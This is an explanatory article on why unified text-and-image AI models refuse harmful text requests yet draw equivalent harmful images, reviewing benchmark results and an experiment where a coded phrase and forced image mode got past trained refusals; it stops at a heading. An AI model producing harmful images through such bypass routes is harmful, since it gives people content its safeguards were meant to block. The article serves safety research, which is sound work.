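# Unsafe image generation by unified models that refuse equivalent text requests

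## How unified models write text, draw images and refuse

A unified multimodal model, or unified model, is an AI model that takes in and produces both text and images using one set of weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Many unified models were developed from language models, which developers commonly train to decline harmful requests. But researchers have found that several unified models decline harmful requests in text and still produce an image when a user makes a similar request in image mode.

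In a small experiment, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) reproduced the pattern without harmful content by using pictures of feet as a stand-in for forbidden material. Their paper, *Modal Aphasia*, describes how they trained Janus-Pro, an open unified model from DeepSeek, to refuse requests for such pictures, even with deliberate misspellings, while still agreeing to draw benches and other ordinary things. When the retrained model could reply in words, it declined 89% of the requests that mentioned feet. When the researchers switched to its standard image mode, which skips the verbal reply and starts drawing directly, the model still drew feet.

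The experiment is somewhat artificial. Before the refusal training, the researchers had taught the model to draw feet in response to an obscure phrase, "secondary balance units". They mainly wanted to see whether the phrase would get past the refusals, and it usually did. The model declined only 24% of requests that used it, averaged over three training runs whose results varied a good deal. The researchers also assumed a provider whose users cannot force the model straight into drawing. But anyone can download Janus-Pro, and people who run it at home normally use the image mode to get a picture.

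### What counts as a unified model

In the arrangement that predates unified models, a chatbot writes a description of the picture and passes it to a separate image generator, which receives nothing else from the conversation. In a unified model, the network that reads the request also does some or all of the drawing.

Researchers disagree about how much of the work it has to do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Janus*, the paper on Janus-Pro's predecessor, draw the line strictly. If a language model merely feeds its output to a ready-made image generator, they call the arrangement "tool utilization" and do not regard it as truly unified, because the language model cannot draw anything by itself. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, define the class by what a model can do. Write $T_U$ for the set of understanding tasks (such as answering a question about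 a photo) and $T_G$ for the set of generation tasks (such as drawing one). A model is unified if the set of tasks $I$ that it supports satisfies

$$I \cap T_U \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad I \cap T_G \neq \varnothing$$

The model may support any combination of tasks that includes at least one from each set. The definition does not specify which component produces the pixels.

Safety researchers mostly follow the looser usage. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for unified models, tests SEED-X alongside Janus-Pro, although Wu and colleagues mark SEED-X as dependent on an external image generator. The looser usage seems right for safety questions, since a harmful picture does the same damage whichever component produced it. "Image pathway" therefore means everything in a model that helps to produce a picture, including any separate decoder, and "text side"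 means the part or mode that answers in words.

### Three designs

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software samples one, and the chosen token joins the input for the next step. Janus-Pro and Emu3 extend this method to pictures. A tokenizer divides an image into small patches and assigns each patch a number from a fixed list, so that a picture becomes a sequence much like a sentence. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EAR*, a method for removing unwanted content from such models, write the probability of an image $y$ given a prompt $p$ as

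$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, p)$$

Each image token $y_i$ depends on the prompt and the image tokens before it, just as each word in a sentence depends on the words before it.

Show-o2 and BAGEL are hybrids that write text token by token but draw by diffusion, the technique behind Stable Diffusion and most other dedicated image generators. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images and have the network predict the noise. To draw, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, each guided by the prompt. Fan and colleagues point out that diffusion revises the whole canvas at every step, whereas a token-based model finalizes one patch at a time. Because of this difference, safety methods that developers built for one kind of drawing do not automatically work for the other.

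BLIP3-o and OmniGen2 use the third design, in which a language model steers a separate diffusion decoder. The language model processes the request and passes its internal representation to the decoder, which draws the image. This connection can carry far more information than the old chatbot arrangement, which passes only a written description. However, this design is the closest to what Wu and colleagues would exclude.

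Lee and colleagues also list models that blur these boundaries by using a diffusion-like process for text as well as images. Nobody outside the companies that build the leading commercial systems knows how they work. Aerni and colleagues argue that OpenAI's GPT-5 represents text and images in a common space, since it can edit a picture accurately over several messages, but they acknowledge that it may call a separate sub-model to draw.

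### One request through Janus-Pro

Janus-Pro is the easiest design to follow from end to end, and researchers have used it in much of the work on this problem. Suppose a user asks for a photo of a bench.

According to Hugging Face's documentation for *Janus*, the user must first set a parameter to either text or image, and the model does not mix the two in one output. So the user or the software around the model, rather than the model itself, decides whether to produce an image.

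The tokenizer turns the request into numbers, and a template marks them as the user's turn and opens a turn for the reply. In image mode, the software rather than the model then supplies the first token of the reply, the start-of-image token. After it, a token-based unified model writes image tokens instead of words.

The whole sequence now goes through the transformer, the large network that makes up most of the model. Its output goes to a prediction head, a final layer that scores every candidate for the next token. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such heads. The language model's original head predicts words from a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries. A second head, added for drawing, predicts image tokens from a codebook of 16,384 entries.

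Before sampling, the software sharpens the influence of the prompt. It computes the scores twice, once with the prompt ($l_c$) and once with the prompt blanked out ($l_u$), and combines them:

$$l_g = l_u + s\,(l_c - l_u)$$

Wu and colleagues set $s$ to 5 by default in the original Janus, whose architecture Janus-Pro keeps. The formula therefore multiplies any difference the prompt makes to a score by five. This keeps pictures faithful to the request, and it works the same way for harmful requests as for harmless ones.

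The software samples one image token, feeds it back into the model, and repeats. Janus-Pro works with pictures of 384 by 384 pixels and shrinks each side by a factor of 16, so a complete picture is a 24 by 24 grid of 576 tokens. Each token is an index number in a codebook, a table that pairs each index with a short vector (eight numbers long in Hugging Face's default configuration) encoding the look of a small patch. The software looks up every index, and a decoder network converts the resulting grid of vectors into pixels. The decoder receives no text, so it has no access to the user's prompt. Hugging Face's sample code runs from the prompt to a saved image file without a safety check.

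If the user had chosen text mode, the same transformer would have processed the same words, but the reply would have started empty and the word head would have scored the first token. The reply could then have opened with "Sure", "Sorry" or anything else in the vocabulary. The image head has no entries for words, since all 16,384 of its candidates represent pieces of an image.

### What a refusal is

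Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a language model to continue whatever text it is given. Developers add refusals afterwards, usually by two methods.

Safety fine-tuning uses examples. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with an answer that politely declines, and train the model to reproduce those answers. The objective is the same one that Wu and colleagues use for training Janus in general,

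$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

which falls as the weights $\theta$ make each correct next token more probable. For a refusal example, the correct tokens are the words of the refusal. Developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, as Aerni and colleagues did with their benches, because a model that trains on refusals alone tends to refuse everything.

In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one. When the request is harmful, the better answer is normally a refusal.

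A refusal is ordinary text output that training has made probable after certain kinds of request. Peng and colleagues measured this probability in Qwen2.5-7B, the language model from which Show-o2 and BAGEL were built. Across 630 unsafe prompts, about 94% of the probability for the first token of the reply was on words that begin a refusal. Whether the model refuses seems to depend heavily on that first token, and in Janus-Pro's image mode the software fills it in before the model replies.

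Refusal rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies recognise refusals in the same way. Peng and colleagues had an automated judge label the replies of the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B to malicious text requests. The judge counted only 27% of the replies as refusals but rated 98% as safe. The gap probably arises because the judge counts a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly says it is declining. A reply that steers to something harmless without saying so is rated safe but not counted as a refusal.

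A model can learn to refuse without deliberate safety training. Peng and colleagues list Janus-Pro as built on the base version of DeepSeek's language model, which has no chat training, and do not include it among their safety-aligned models. It still refused 39.8% of their harmful text requests and none of their image requests, though the two sets of prompts were different. Janus-Pro may well have learned to refuse from examples in the ordinary dialogue data used in the later stages of its training.

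### Where else a request can be stopped

Model-level refusal, in which the model declines a request in its own words, is one of several barriers a developer can put between a harmful request and a harmful picture.

- A prompt filter reads the request before the model does. It may be a list of banned words or a small classifier, and it blocks the request outright. The user gets an error message or an empty reply.
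- An output filter inspects the finished picture and withholds it if a detector finds, say, nudity. It does not depend on how the user phrased the request, which makes it harder to fool with euphemisms, but it can only catch what the detector recognises.
- The weights themselves may be unable to draw the content. Developers can try to keep such images out of the training data, or they can change a finished model so that it loses the ability, which researchers call concept erasure.

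A block by either filter is a system-level refusal, which Lee and colleagues count separately from model-level refusals in commercial products. The distinction matters for open models because someone who downloads the weights can leave out filters that a company running the model on its own servers could apply to every request.

Changes to a model's weights remain when someone downloads it, but they have weaknesses. Aerni and colleagues describe the usual way to clean training data as deleting images whose captions contain suspect words. This misses explicit images with innocent captions, and the model learns from them. Concept erasure instead changes a model that has already been trained. Fan and colleagues retrain Janus-Pro so that a prompt for unwanted content produces roughly what a substitute prompt would have produced. They have to anticipate how users might word the request, since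 erasing one word may not affect its synonyms.

An erased model also does not refuse requests. It draws something else instead, so its safety would not show up in a count of refusals.

### Two measures of the gap

It helps to distinguish the refusal gap from the harm gap. Both work best with matched requests, in which a researcher asks one model for the same harmful content twice, once as text and once as an image. The refusal gap is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses in text minus the share it refuses in image generation. The harm gap is the share of its image outputs that judges find harmful minus the share of its text outputs that they find harmful. For both measures, a positive number means that the image pathway does worse.

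The refusal gap and the harm gap can have opposite signs. A model might refuse 60 of 100 harmful requests in text and answer the other 40 harmfully. In image mode, it might refuse none but draw so poorly that only 20 of the 100 pictures show what the user wanted. Its refusal gap (text refusals minus image refusals) would be 60 points, and its harm gap (harmful images minus harmful text answers) would be minus 20. The image pathway would be unprotected but still produce less harm than the text pathway. With a better decoder, it would produce more harmful pictures, because the model would still refuse nothing.

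This raises three questions. How large are the two gaps in real models? Which model families show them, given that their designs produce images so differently? Has later safety work on the image pathway closed the gaps, or only moved the point at which a request gets through?

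## Results for open-weight models

Chameleon, which Meta published in 2024, is an early unified model that treats words and pictures as a single stream of tokens. Lee and colleagues write that Meta included safety examples in its fine-tuning. Meta then tested the model on 20,000 crowd-sourced prompts and in 445 red-team sessions, in which people try to get harmful output. The version Meta released, however, accepts pictures but outputs only text. An outside project, Anole, later restored the model's ability to generate images, but neither of the two broad safety benchmarks for unified models covers Anole.

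Peng and colleagues could therefore test only Chameleon's text output, which was extremely cautious. They rated 99.8% of its replies to harmful text requests as safe, and it refused at least 93% of harmful requests that involved a picture. It also had the lowest score in their study on an ordinary test of questions about pictures (24.5%, against 83.8% for BAGEL). They attribute this to indiscriminate refusal, but weak image understanding could also explain it.

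Of the nine open unified models in the study, Chameleon is the only one that Peng and colleagues list as safety-aligned, and also the only one whose image generation they could not use. They add that developers generally do no further safety training after teaching a language model to generate images. Any text refusals by the other eight models therefore probably come from the language models they were built on or, as may be the case for Janus-Pro, from ordinary dialogue data. These eight models probably had no refusal training for image generation.

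### Refusals in text and in image mode

Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, contains 630 harmful requests for text and 390 for images. An automated judge, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, checks each output twice, once alongside the request and once on its own. An output counts as unsafe if it fails either check. The table covers the eight open models that can generate images.

| Model | Text requests refused | Image requests refused | Unsafe text replies | Unsafe images | Harm gap (points) |
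|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | 51.9% | 0% | 10.6% | 34.1% | +23.5 |
| Tar-1.5B | 50.3% | 0% | 12.4% | 31.3% | +18.9 |
| Harmon | 42.7% | 0% | 20.3% | 27.7% | +7.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 39.8% | 0% | 36.5% | 33.8% | −2.7 |
| Tar-7B | 30.8% | 0% | 34.0% | 41.8% | +7.8 |
| BAGEL | 16.2% | 0% | 48.6% | 36.4% | −12.2 |
| Emu3 | 2.1% | 0% | 82.7% | 29.2% | −53.5 |
| JanusFlow | 1.4% | 0% | 83.8% | 23.8% | −60.0 |

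None of the eight models refused any image requests, so each model's refusal gap equals its text refusal rate. Show-o2, Harmon, Janus-Pro and both sizes of Tar refuse text requests but generate images for the equivalent image requests. BAGEL shows this pattern only weakly, refusing about one text request in six. Emu3 and JanusFlow refuse almost no text requests, so it would be misleading to say that their refusals fail to carry over to images.

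The open models' refusal rates of zero seem to mean that the software produced a picture every time. The judge can only label a picture safe or unsafe, so a refusal presumably registers only when no picture comes back. The procedure can record refusals, since Google's Gemini image model refused 22% of the same requests.

Because the judge counts only explicit refusals, the text column probably understates how often text replies are safe. In text mode, Show-o2 refused about half of the requests, but 89% of its replies were safe, compared with 66% of its outputs in image mode.

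All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer open models may behave differently.

### How often the pictures are harmful

Lee and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful output. Despite the name, the rate also covers requests that use no special trick. Three AI judges rate each output, and the researchers average the verdicts. Ten of the open models in their benchmark produce both text and images.

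| Model | Text-to-image ASR | Text-to-text ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% | +45.1 |
| UniPic2.0 | 65.3% | 47.9% | +17.4 |
| BLIP3-o | 61.6% | 47.7% | +13.9 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% | +13.8 |
| SEED-X | 57.8% | 45.1% | +12.7 |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% | +12.3 |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | 54.1% | +11.7 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.3% | +11.5 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 49.8% | +9.8 |
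| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 43.1% | −0.5 |

Eight of the ten models have a harm gap of 10 to 17 points. Show-o stands out because of its text score, and Nexus-GEN because of its image score.

Show-o's text score is low, but this does not mean that it refuses well. Lee and colleagues publish refusal rates only for commercial systems. However, their severity score, the average risk rating (ARR), puts a ceiling on how often an open model can have refused. A refusal scores 0, a harmless output 1, and a harmful output 2 or 3. Suppose that a model refuses a share $r$ of requests and answers a share $h$ harmfully, with average severity $s$. Then

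$$\text{ARR} = (1 - r - h) + s\,h$$

Since $s$ cannot exceed 3,

$$r \le 1 + 2h - \text{ARR}$$

For Show-o's text replies, $h$ is 0.155 and the ARR is 1.19, so it refused at most about 12% of the requests. This bound is approximate because the two scores may weight the harm categories slightly differently. At least 70% of its replies must have been neither harmful nor refusals, most likely because Show-o is a weak language model that gives useless answers. In another task, the harmful request was written inside a picture. Show-o's ASR was 0 and its ARR was exactly 1.00, so it gave no harmful answers and no refusals, probably because it could not read the request.

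Show-o2, the successor to Show-o, starts from a much stronger language model. The harm gap fell from 45 points to 12, but only because harmful text replies rose from 15.5% to 54.1%. Harmful images also became slightly more common, so a smaller harm gap does not necessarily mean a safer model.

Nexus-GEN's text score is typical, but only 43% of its image outputs were harmful, the lowest rate among these models. Lee and colleagues do not say why. They describe open models in general as producing output whether or not the request is safe, so Nexus-GEN may draw the requested harm less faithfully.

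The same bound implies that Nexus-GEN refused at most 33% of text requests. The ceilings for the other eight models range from 23% to 27%. These are lower than the rates Peng and colleagues found for Show-o2, which refused 52% of text requests, and Janus-Pro, which refused 40%. The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference. Peng and colleagues extended AdvBench, a collection of bluntly harmful instructions. Lee and colleagues placed each dangerous element in an ordinary context, because crude filters often catch requests that are too explicit. Open models may refuse blatant requests but miss the same kind of harm in a more natural setting. If so, the harm gaps in UniSAFE come from models that did not refuse many text requests either.

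### Why the benchmarks disagree about harm

The two groups of researchers tested three of the same models but measured different harm gaps. Lee and colleagues measured a gap of +14 points for Janus-Pro and +12 for BAGEL, while Peng and colleagues measured −3 and −12. Show-o2's gap was positive in both studies but twice as large in Peng and colleagues'.

Neither study uses strictly matched requests. Lee and colleagues wrote 781 target descriptions for images and another 1,226 for text, with somewhat different harm categories. Peng and colleagues took their image requests from one existing dataset and their text requests from another. A gap in harm between image and text outputs can therefore arise just because one set of requests more easily produces harmful output.

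The choice of judge matters at least as much. Peng and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with a version of their judge that has 235 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. The results below cover only the check that takes the request into account.

| Model | Unsafe images, small judge | Unsafe images, large judge | Unsafe text, small judge | Unsafe text, large judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
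| BAGEL | 20.7% | 39.9% | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| Janus-Pro | 19.4% | 40.4% | 33.8% | 36.8% |
| Tar-7B | 20.4% | 45.5% | 25.7% | 21.0% |

The larger judge found about twice as many unsafe images as the smaller one. Its verdicts on text were barely different for BAGEL and Janus-Pro, and milder for Tar-7B. With this judge, the harm gap rose from −14 points to +4 for Janus-Pro, from −5 to +25 for Tar-7B, and from −26 to −9 for BAGEL.

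Peng and colleagues conclude that their main results may slightly underestimate some risks, but the large judge flagged twice as many images as the small one, which is more than a slight difference. The large judge is not necessarily more accurate, though, and may be flagging images that people would consider acceptable. In a separate check, human annotators agreed with the small judge on 92% of the image outputs, while the two judges agreed with each other on only 71% to 75% of the images from these three models.

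Estimates of how often typical open models produce a harmful picture range from roughly 20% to 40% of image requests in Peng and colleagues' set to around 60% in Lee and colleagues'. The refusal gap is not uncertain in this way, because a judge is unlikely to mistake a picture for a refusal.

### Safe because the model cannot draw it

Results for BAGEL suggest that many of its images are safe only because the model failed to draw what the user wanted. Peng and colleagues break down its images by type of harm, with 30 requests for each type.

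| Type of request | Safe images from BAGEL |
|---|---|
| Self-harm | 20% |
| Dangerous behaviour | 40% |
| Sexual content | 47% |
| Violation of public order | 53% |
| Insults and hatred | 57% |
| Illegal activities | 63% |
| Financial privacy | 67% |
| Religion | 67% |
| Blood and violence | 73% |
| Politics | 80% |
| Indifference to suffering | 80% |
| Privacy of public figures | 90% |
| Personal identity documents | 90% |

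With only 30 requests per row, small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between self-harm (6 safe pictures out of 30) and identity documents (27 out of 30) is too large for that.

Peng and colleagues suggest that either alignment or a limited ability to depict identities could explain the good privacy results. Limited ability seems much more likely. BAGEL refused none of the image requests, and only 32% of its text answers to harmful questions about identity documents were safe. If it had learned to protect such documents, its text answers should have been safer. A convincing forged document also needs small, legible print, which image generators often get wrong, while a picture of self-harm does not.

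The order of the categories may differ for other models. Lee and colleagues examined OmniGen2 and two commercial systems and found them relatively robust on sexual content, BAGEL's third-worst category here, but especially weak on violence between people.

Tar-7B's image edits are a clearer example of output that is probably safe because the model is bad at the task. Peng and colleagues asked Tar-7B and BAGEL to edit harmless pictures in harmful ways, and neither refused any request. Tar-7B had 85% of its edits rated safe, against 45% for BAGEL, but it scored 33.5 on an ordinary editing test, where BAGEL scored 69.4. When generating pictures from scratch, Tar-7B had the highest share of unsafe pictures of all eight models.

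The results from Lee and colleagues fit this account. OmniGen2's ASR is 55.8% when it generates an image from a text prompt, 44.9% when it edits an image, 26.1% when it combines two images and 17.4% when it edits over several turns. Nexus-GEN shows a similar decline. It is more likely that these models lose track of the instructions as the task gets more complicated than that they become more careful. BAGEL, a stronger editor, still reaches 60.2% over several turns.

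Open models that are better at drawing also tend to produce more unsafe images. Peng and colleagues score each model on T2I-CompBench, a test of how faithfully a model draws complicated harmless prompts. Across the eight open models, that score correlates at about 0.88 with the share of unsafe images in the table of refusals above. JanusFlow has the lowest score and the fewest unsafe images. Show-o2 and Tar-7B have the two highest scores. Tar-7B also has the highest share of unsafe images, and Show-o2 has the third-highest.

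Lee and colleagues report a weaker correlation of 0.53 between image ASR and GenEval, another drawing test. They call it strong and take it as a sign that developers neglect safety as they improve their models. But they list only four models for this comparison, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. The eight-model figure is better evidence, though the sample is still small. Neither correlation can show whether drawing skill itself raises the harm or whether the better models differ in some other way.

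### Comparison with diffusion models

Peng and colleagues conclude that open unified models are less safe than specialised models, particularly at generation. But they tested no dedicated image generators, so their results don't show whether unified models that refuse no image requests are any worse than such generators, which have no text side that could refuse.

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five unified models (BAGEL, Janus, Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U) with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Large Turbo. They switched off all external safety filters and did not measure text refusals, so their results cover only the images the models themselves generate.

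They used 1,184 prompts from five sets:

- 500 toxic posts from the message board 4chan
- 404 prompts from Lexica, a site that collects Stable Diffusion pictures and the prompts behind them
- 220 prompts from I2P, an existing collection for testing unsafe image generation
- 30 short prompts that insert an unsafe phrase into a fixed template
- 30 longer, more descriptive versions of the template prompts

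Each model generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 82,880. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated content classifier, labelled each image as safe or unsafe. Its labels matched human labels on 89% of a sample of 400 images.

Leng and colleagues report that the unified models produced more unsafe pictures on all five prompt sets. On the long template prompts, the classifier flagged 28% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20% of those from the Turbo version. For the unified models, the share ranged from 30% for TokenFlow to 61% for Janus-Pro.

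The extra results in their appendix are less uniform. With a filter that removes explicit pictures, BAGEL's unsafe rate on the short template prompts fell to 26.7%, slightly below the 27.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. With a different classifier, Janus did better than both Stable Diffusion models on both template sets. FLUX.1-schnell, another diffusion model, had an unsafe rate of 35% on the long template prompts, higher than TokenFlow's 30%. The unified models are less safe on average in these tests, but not "consistently" so.

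Leng and colleagues argue that the difference arises because unified models understand difficult prompts better, while Stable Diffusion tends to produce garbled pictures that the classifier counts as safe. They do not attribute it to poor safety training. To test this explanation, they took 50 linguistically complex prompts from the 4chan set and wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the unsafe words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures for 80% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones. For the Turbo version, the figures were 66% and 66.5%. The unsafe words were probably not the cause, since the harmless versions failed about as often. No unified model exceeded 5.5% on either set. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the garbled pictures from unsafe prompts as safe.

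By a rough calculation, damaged pictures could account for some of the difference, though probably not all of it. With the explicit-picture filter in place, 2.7% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew for the 4chan prompts were unsafe, against 14.4% for BAGEL. If 80% of the Stable Diffusion pictures were damaged, about 13.5% of the intact ones would be unsafe, close to BAGEL's rate. The same correction raises the Turbo version's rate only from 1.4% to about 4%. The correction is also probably too large, because the researchers chose the 50 prompts for their complexity, so the damage rate over all 500 is likely to be lower. Surprisingly, a leading image generator failed on three-quarters of harmless but slangy sentences, and the way the researchers ran it may have contributed.

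A test in Chinese gives clearer support to the comprehension argument. When the researchers translated the long template prompts into Chinese, Janus still produced unsafe pictures 18% of the time. Both Stable Diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures, but only because they could not understand Chinese, so their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the prompt.

Leng and colleagues also found that three of the models made prompts less toxic when rephrasing them. They had suspected that a unified model's language side might elaborate on a prompt and make it more toxic before the drawing begins. To test this, they asked the models to rephrase the long template prompts in words and scored the results with Perspective API, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.368 to 0.247 for BAGEL, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus-Pro.

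Janus-Pro toned down these prompts the most in text mode, yet it had the highest unsafe rate on the same set in image mode. The softening of harmful language in its text does not seem to carry over to its images.

Lee and colleagues found their highest text-to-image ASR, 73.1%, in Qwen-Image, which they tested only on tasks that produce images. A capable image generator can evidently do at least as badly as models that also write text. This fits the evidence on drawing skill better than the view that combining text and images is dangerous in itself.

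### Design or training history

Either gap is hard to predict from a unified model's design. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the token-based models Janus-Pro and Emu3 refused no image requests, and the same was true of Show-o2, BAGEL and JanusFlow, which use diffusion or a closely related method. They did not test BLIP3-o or OmniGen2, which steer a separate diffusion decoder, so there is less evidence on refusals by models of that type.

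Lee and colleagues measured harm gaps in models of all three designs. The gap is 13.8 points for Janus-Pro, 12.3 for BAGEL, 11.7 for Show-o2, 13.9 for BLIP3-o and 11.5 for OmniGen2. These gaps fall within 2.4 points of each other, even though the models generate images in very different ways. Nexus-GEN, like some of these models, has a separate image decoder but shows no gap, so models of similar design can differ more than models of different designs.

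Training history better predicts the refusal gap, which equals the text refusal rate because none of the models refuse image requests. In Peng and colleagues' table, the five models that started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, which already refused some requests, all refuse at least 16% of harmful text requests. JanusFlow started from a base model without such training and refuses 1.4%. Janus-Pro is the exception, since it also started from a base model but refuses 40%.

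However, the starting model does not fully determine how often a unified model refuses. Show-o2 and BAGEL both began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but Show-o2 refuses 52% of the text requests and BAGEL 16%. The two sizes of Tar share a design, but the smaller one refuses 50% and the larger one 31%. How developers train a model to generate images must matter a good deal, and Peng and colleagues suggest that the mix of training data is one likely factor.

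Refusing text requests does not seem to make a model's image generation safer. The models that refuse most in text do not generate fewer unsafe images. Show-o2 has the highest text refusal rate of the eight models, but it produces a higher share of unsafe images than Emu3 or JanusFlow, which refuse almost no text requests. An open-weight model's score on an ordinary image-generation benchmark is a better predictor of how many unsafe images it will produce than its text refusal rate.

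## Why refusals learned in text do not reach the image pathway

Show-o2 refuses about half of harmful text requests but generates an image for every harmful image request. Both results come from the same weights, so something must stop the refusals from carrying over to images. Research on unified models suggests four possible causes. Image mode may give the model no chance to refuse. Refusal training may change only the text a model writes. Training a language model to generate images may damage its refusals. A model may also detect harm in a request without acting on it. More than one of these causes can apply to the same model.

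### Image mode leaves no room for a refusal

Peng and colleagues blame the "decoupled generation pipeline" of open models, which they say makes it structurally difficult to refuse unsafe image requests. A short formula shows what this means for a token-based model. Write $p$ for the prompt, $s$ for the start-of-image token and $y$ for the image tokens that follow it. If the model is free to choose between words and a picture, the probability that it produces a particular picture is

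$$P(s, y \mid p) = P(s \mid p)\,P(y \mid p, s)$$

Here $P(s \mid p)$ is the probability that the model decides to draw, and $P(y \mid p, s)$ is the probability of the image it then produces. A model that has learned to refuse has a low $P(s \mid p)$ for harmful prompts, because most of the probability goes to words such as "Sorry". In image mode, however, the software inserts $s$ before the model produces anything, so the decision to draw no longer depends on the prompt or the weights. A model that would have opened its reply with "Sorry" 99% of the time still goes straight to its first image token. In models that draw by diffusion, the software does the equivalent by starting the denoising process.

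All eight open models that Peng and colleagues tested had an image refusal rate of zero. The simplest explanation is that the models' inclination to refuse in text has no influence in image mode. If it had any, the more cautious models should have refused at least occasionally.

The zeros are weak evidence, though, of whether the models would refuse if the software let them. Even a model inclined to refuse every time would have scored zero, because the software gave it no way to refuse. Aerni and colleagues had to train Janus-Pro to choose between text and image output before they could measure how often it refused to draw.

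Some unified models can't learn to refuse image requests because their method of generating images always outputs an image. Aerni and colleagues left Harmon, another open unified model, out of their safety experiment for this reason. A developer who wanted Harmon to refuse would need to add a separate step before image generation starts.

Image mode also explains the refusal gap better than it explains harmful pictures. The inserted token makes the model draw but doesn't determine what it draws. A model that can't respond in words could still answer a harmful request with a harmless picture, such as an empty room. Something else must explain why the models draw what the user asked for.

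### Refusal training changes words and leaves pictures alone

The most direct evidence comes from the feet experiment by Aerni and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They trained Janus-Pro in two stages, updating only the language backbone in each. The backbone is the part of the model that processes both words and image tokens.

In the first stage, the researchers used 50 photographs to train the model to associate feet with a code phrase, "secondary balance units". They chose this phrase because it hints vaguely at feet but returned fewer than ten Google results. It imitates the coded language that some online forums use for illicit material. For every photograph of feet, they added 32 ordinary pictures to preserve the model's ability to draw other things.

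The second stage taught the model to refuse. The training data paired 110 requests for pictures of feet with the same one-sentence refusal, and 110 harmless requests with a short acceptance followed by the start-of-image token. The examples ended there, so this stage apparently contained no pictures. In terms of the formula, the researchers directly trained only the decision to draw, although the drawing itself could also have changed because the same weights do both jobs.

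To measure refusals, they let the model generate the start of its reply. They sampled 512 replies to each of four prompts, which asked for one foot or a pair of feet in either the plain or the coded wording. Every reply was either the trained refusal or the start of an image. The refusal rates were 89% for the plain word and 24% for the code phrase. The models accepted all the harmless requests in a separate set.

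The average of 24% describes none of the three training runs well. Two of the models never refused the coded phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. Every model refused the coded phrase much less often than the plain word, but how much less depended on chance. Aerni and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't know the code could not test for this, and so could not tell whether a run had produced a model that usually refuses the phrase.

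The researchers used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check the pictures from the usual image mode, and counted only those that clearly showed feet. The refusal training had not reduced the models' ability to draw feet. The models also kept their general drawing ability, scoring 0.73 on the GenEval test against 0.74 for the original Janus-Pro.

#### What the code word shows

Aerni and colleagues attribute the coded result to what they call modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something accurately but cannot describe it in words. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist for each poster, and the descriptions failed 45%. Telling the model to visualise the poster before describing it did not solve the problem.

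The same pattern appeared under controlled conditions when researchers trained Janus-Pro and Harmon to draw 600 synthetic portraits, each linked to an invented name. The models learned to draw the right eyes, hair and accessories, but their answers to multiple-choice questions about the same people were barely better than guessing, which would be right about 20% of the time. Training had changed only the language backbone, so the knowledge was in the same weights that produced the wrong answers. Sharing weights evidently does not guarantee that a model can use in writing what it learned by drawing.

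If Janus-Pro learned "secondary balance units" only as something to draw, its text side would not have connected the phrase with the forbidden subject. That is plausible, but the safety experiment did not test whether the model could explain the phrase in text. The model may also have failed to refuse simply because the refusal examples never contained the phrase. A text-only model might miss an unfamiliar code word too.

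Code words can explain only a small part of the refusal gap, because most of the benchmark requests are in ordinary language. Several models also refuse similar text requests, so they can already interpret such requests.

#### What the forced drawings show

The image-mode result matters more for the refusal gap because it also holds for the plain word, which the models had learned to refuse.

The experiment covers only one model and one harmless subject, and 110 refusals are far fewer than a developer would normally use. The first stage had just strengthened the model's ability to draw feet, which may have made that ability unusually hard to suppress. The 89% comes from only two short prompts, sampled many times, so it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a wider range of plain requests.

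Still, the training method makes this result unsurprising. The loss rewarded the model for writing a refusal but never penalised it for drawing feet. More extensive refusal training might have some effect on drawing, but this is unlikely in the open models, which usually learn to refuse before they can draw. Show-o2, BAGEL, Tar and Harmon inherited their refusals from their language models at that earlier stage, so the examples behind those refusals could hardly have taught them what not to draw.

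### Refusals that weaken when a model learns to draw

A language model that learns to draw after it has learned to refuse may also lose its refusals, because the new training changes the weights that hold them.

Peng and colleagues compared five unified models with the Qwen2.5 language models they were built from. The table shows the share of replies to harmful text requests that their judge rated safe both when given the reply alone and when given the reply with the request.

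| Language model | Unified model | Safe text replies before | Safe text replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Tar-1.5B | 96.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harmon | 96.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Show-o2 | 98.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | 98.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BAGEL | 98.1% | 51.4% |

All five became less safe, but by very different amounts, from 9 percentage points for Show-o2 and Tar-1.5B to 47 for BAGEL.

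#### The first-token test

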